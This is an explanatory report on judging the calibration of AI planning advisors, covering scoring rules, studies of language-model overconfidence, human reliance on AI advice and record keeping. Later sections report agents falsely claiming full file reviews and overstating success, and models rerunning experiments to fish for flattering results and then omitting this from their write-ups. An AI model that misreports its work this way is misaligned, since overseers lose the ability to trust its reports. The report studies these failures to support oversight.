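A director who reads that the bridge has a 10% chance of closing can't tell from the figure alone whether it is accurate. Its accuracy depends on how often the bridge, or something like it, closed the other times the advisor gave a 10% chance. Even an accurate figure can do harm if the director misreads it or can't act on it.

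### Scoring a stated probability

An advisor is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, an analyst groups past forecasts by their stated probability and calculates how often the events in each group happened. Plotting the observed frequencies against the stated probabilities gives a calibration curve, which follows the diagonal if the advisor is perfectly calibrated. If events with a stated chance of 90% happen only 60% of the time, the curve is below the diagonal there, and the advisor is overconfident.

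Calibration isn't enough by itself. Suppose that nine of ten convoys on the main road arrive on time, and five of ten on the hill road. An advisor that gives every convoy a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated, because 14 of the 20 arrive, but it is no help in choosing a road. The Brier score takes account of this. It is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

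| Advisor | Main road | Hill road | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 90% | 50% | 0.170 |
| Same figure for every convoy | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | 0.254 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an advisor gets its best expected score by stating what it believes. If it believes that an event has probability q but states p, its expected score is

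q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The advisor's stated probability p doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. An advisor that believes 90% but states 50% to be safe adds 0.16 to its expected score, so blanket hedging and exaggeration both worsen the expected score. The score works as an incentive only if it has consequences, for example if the agency uses it to choose between suppliers.

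The Brier score barely penalizes errors about rare disasters, which matters for high-stakes plans. If an advisor puts a disaster at 1 in 1,000 when the true chance is 1 in 50, its expected Brier score rises by only 0.0004. A logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, would rise by 0.04, a much larger penalty, but the agency would still need many cases to detect the difference.

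The AUC separately measures how well an advisor distinguishes successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The informative and overconfident advisors both get 0.74, because both rank the main road above the hill road. An analyst could therefore correct the overconfident advisor by adjusting its probabilities. Adjustment wouldn't help the advisor that always answers 70%, because it gives every convoy the same probability.

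### Scoring the plans the advisor chose

The agency should also compare predicted and actual results for the recommended plans alone, because a planner that picks the plan with the best predicted result tends to pick one it has overestimated (the optimizer's curse).

Suppose the simulator's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, and the advisor picks the best of ten equally good plans. An analyst who checks all ten predictions will find no bias, but the winner's prediction is about 15 tonnes too high on average. If chance events on the road change each delivery by another 20 tonnes or so, the average gap between predicted and actual deliveries over ten recommended plans has a standard error of about 7 tonnes, so a 15-tonne overestimate would probably be detectable.

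The analyst can use the same records to test the advisor's ranges. About eight of ten results should fall inside its 80% ranges, with misses on both sides. If nearly all the misses fall below the ranges, the advisor isn't correcting enough for the way it picked the plan. The analyst should use the figures the director saw, after any correction. Plans the director chose over the advisor's recommendation belong in a separate group, because they were selected differently.

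### Language models answering questions

An advisor that explains its plans in words probably uses a language model, and the director can ask it how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how sure they were of their answers. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right.

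The gap between the models' stated confidence and their true chance of being right depended on how hard the question was. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true chance did, an error people also make. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated and true chances, compared with 0.48 for the others.

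Newer models vary widely in how well they score on tests of stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options with 25% confidence each time earns a Brier score of 0.1875, and lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's most recent. Brier scores reward knowledge as well as calibration, but these results still show that an agency can't assume a new model is well calibrated and has to test the one it uses.

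*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on a task closer to staff work, searching a folder of financial documents for answers that took two to five linked look-ups. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was nearly always above 90% and averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of those answers were right. Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy. When it stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and 94.8% of its answers were right. With irrelevant documents added to the folder, its confidence on such answers averaged 93.5%, but 88.9% were right.

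The test had only 41 questions, which each model attempted three times. The grading software marked some correct answers as wrong, so the models were probably less overconfident than the results suggest. Across six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the cluttered folder were given with at least 80% confidence. This fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading, but high confidence was still not a reliable sign that an answer was correct.

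### Agents judging their own work

Models seem to judge their own work less well than their answers to questions, and a recommended plan is a piece of work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked.

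| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers could barely tell good code from bad, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. The models' estimates from before any code existed did slightly better, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.64, though the differences may be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. A relief plan with a neat timetable and map could have the same effect, so it is worth asking the planner to estimate the task's difficulty before it starts.

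Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. The GPT model lowered its estimates equally for good and bad code, and a simple statistical adjustment based on known outcomes calibrated it better. The other two models lowered their estimates more for code that failed, which suggests they had found real faults, but the samples were too small to be sure.

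Agreement between the models was very weak evidence that they were right. When they estimated their chances in advance, all three agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. Looking for faults reduced agreement to 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared verdicts were right.

Overconfidence of this kind also leads to bad decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half, and accepting all nine would earn nothing on average. The models' choices made sense given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they tended to accept too many contracts. After some failures, GPT-4.5 and the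 Claude Sonnet models earned more, mostly by declining more contracts rather than by getting better at identifying which ones they could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. A cautious decision rule gives a planner little protection if its probabilities are inflated.

More recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 38 to 41.

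### When the claim is about work already done

Directors also rely on statements such as "I checked every road report". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review a set of files and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

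Agents report their own success far more reliably when software can check the result. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on writing mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The models' reports of whether they had succeeded matched the verdict of an independent grader in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and the other ten were all false claims of success.

In most software, an agent's own tests may not cover what the user needs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that 59% of failed submissions came after the agent's own tests had passed. An advisor that checks a plan only in its own simulator has the same problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted 339 false or unsupported claims by type and found that 69.3% overstated success.

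Research write-ups can mislead even when every sentence in them is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's gave no improvement.

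Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which gave a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Both acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that here the search was for a flattering result. An advisor's report should come with an automatic log of every run, including discarded ones, and someone should read the log when the stakes are high.

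### Forecasting public events

AI does much better on questions about public events. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares teams of AI forecasters with professionals. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so an agency's choice of bots matters a good deal. On another benchmark, models have probably matched people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

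These results are impressive, and some of the skill should carry over to planning. A bot that is good at finding base rates and weighing news reports can probably give a useful estimate of tomorrow's rain or next week's fuel price. There are several reasons to be less confident in its estimate of how likely a new relief plan is to work.

Public questions often come with other people's estimates. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), examined the ForecastBench questions for which forecasters receive a market price. Among forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. A model could therefore do quite well on those questions by copying the price, but it would have no market price to copy when estimating whether the hill road will survive the night.

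Forecasts can be accurate on average and still be unreliable where accuracy matters most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

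Forecasting bots also differ from planners in the feedback available, since developers can use hundreds of resolved questions to learn that events a bot rates 90% likely happen only 80% of the time, and correct its forecasts. The correction works only for similar questions. A one-off plan may also be harder than anything in the test set, and Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence is greatest on hard questions. Finally, a planner's search favours plans whose chances of success it overestimates, whereas people choose public forecasting questions without regard to the bot's errors.

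The agency should split the plan's overall chance of success into parts and identify those that resemble questions the advisor has answered before. It can give the advisor's record full weight for forecasts of the river's height, but the record is much weaker evidence for the chance that an untested night convoy reaches the town.

### How people read words and numbers

Even a well-calibrated advisor can be misunderstood if it expresses probabilities in words. Sherman Kent gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65%. When he asked colleagues who had also worked on it what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

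Readers don't necessarily interpret probability words such as "likely" the way official scales define them. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested the UN climate panel's scale in 24 countries. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Putting the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

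Stating uncertainty in numbers also seems to reduce trust less than stating it in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Participants were learning facts rather than deciding whether to send a convoy, so the result may not hold for a director under pressure.

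### What a model knows and what its users think it knows

As a language model writes an answer, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. These probabilities contain some information about whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches users. A total of 301 people read models' answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct.

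When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were (AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, versus 0.75 to 0.78). On the exam questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with the wording. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates became noticeably more accurate.

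On the exam questions, people also had to pick an answer themselves, and matched wording did not raise the share they got right. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models in this study are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o), but this problem doesn't depend on the model, because a warning that advice may be wrong is useful only to someone who has another way to find the answer.

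### Doctors who receive AI advice

Experts don't always use their own knowledge well when they also have a machine's advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, their accuracy was 73.0%. Advice from a standard AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also showed which parts of an X-ray it had relied on, clinicians had a chance to notice that these were the wrong parts, but their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without help.

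In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The probabilities improved diagnoses when the AI was confident but worsened them when it was unsure, with no improvement on average. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the problem to two errors in how the radiologists used the probabilities. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same X-ray.

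There is less direct evidence about military officers. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and overlook errors they don't flag. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief others on the uncertainty in their sources. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from, as may have happened with the report on the Chinese ship. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement of how officers respond to a stated probability.

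### Trust and correct reliance

The agency should care about correct reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting or checking bad advice. More trust is better only if the advice is right. When officials argue that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust the advice or put off acting on it, they assume that more trust is always better. Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues also suggest that the loss of trust is small when the uncertainty is given in numbers.

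Suppose an advisor makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. It marks 30 as doubtful, and 15 of those are right, so 65 of the other 70 are right. The director follows all 70, and the overall result depends on what happens to the 30 doubtful ones.

| What the director does with the 30 doubtful recommendations | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows them all | 80 |
| Asks the district engineer, who is right in 24 cases | 89 |
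| Guesses, and is right in 12 cases | 77 |

A survey would probably record lower trust in both of the last two cases, though one has the best results and the other the worst. The advisor should therefore include a way to check each doubt it reports, such as the engineer's phone number. If no check is possible and the advisor's plan is still the best available, it should tell the director that too.

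The experiment closest to a logistics decision suggests that stating uncertainty can help people act. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they decided whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if ice formed. People who saw the chance of freezing as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. When forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act, but also seeing the probability reduced this reluctance. People did best when they saw the probability together with a recommendation.

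That is good evidence against hiding uncertainty to get people to act. It doesn't show whether a caveat would delay a real convoy, because participants playing managers in an experiment have no superiors who can ask for another study. Setting a deadline and a default plan deals with that risk better than omitting the caveat.

Overconfidence also does more harm as advisors become more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An advisor with that ability could talk a director out of a justified doubt.

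### What record to keep

An agency can judge its own advisor only if it saves the forecasts before it knows the results. For each recommendation, it should record:

- the probabilities and ranges that the director saw, and the versions of the advisor and simulator that produced them
- what would count as success, in terms that leave nothing to argue about afterwards
- what the director decided, and why if it differed from the advice
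- what happened, including any event that nobody had listed

The agency should keep a record of every recommendation, including the ones it rejected. If it records only the plans that went ahead, it can't judge whether directors were right to overrule the advisor. It usually can't find out how a rejected plan would have gone, but it can score some of the forecasts behind that plan. If the advisor gave the bridge a 40% chance of closing and the convoy took another road, the agency can still check whether the bridge closed.

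High-stakes cases are few, so serious miscalibration can go unnoticed. Suppose the advisor gives each of ten plans a 90% chance of success, when the real chance is only 70%. There is still a 15% chance that at least nine will succeed, which would make the advisor look well calibrated. With fifty plans, the chance of at least 45 successes is less than one in a thousand. Twenty plans without a disaster are consistent with a disaster rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

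A short record is more useful for exposing extreme claims. If the advisor gives each of five plans a 97% chance of success and two fail, either the 97% is wrong or something with less than a 1% chance has happened. The agency should then stop relying on such figures rather than wait for a larger sample. It should also check whether the failures had a common cause, since a single flood can ruin several plans at once.

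The agency can get more evidence by asking the advisor for smaller forecasts within each plan, such as whether the convoy will pass the fork by 09:00. Ten of these per plan would give 120 results after a dozen plans. Forecasts made during the same flood tend to be wrong together, so these results are weaker evidence than 120 independent ones. They also test the advisor on ordinary events rather than disasters. Pooling records with other agencies adds more cases of both ordinary events and disasters.

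Replaying old floods is easier but less reliable, because the language model may have read about the outcomes during training. Upgrades are also a problem, because the old model's track record may not apply to the new one. Before switching, the agency can run both versions on the same cases for a while, without acting on the new version's advice, and compare their scores.
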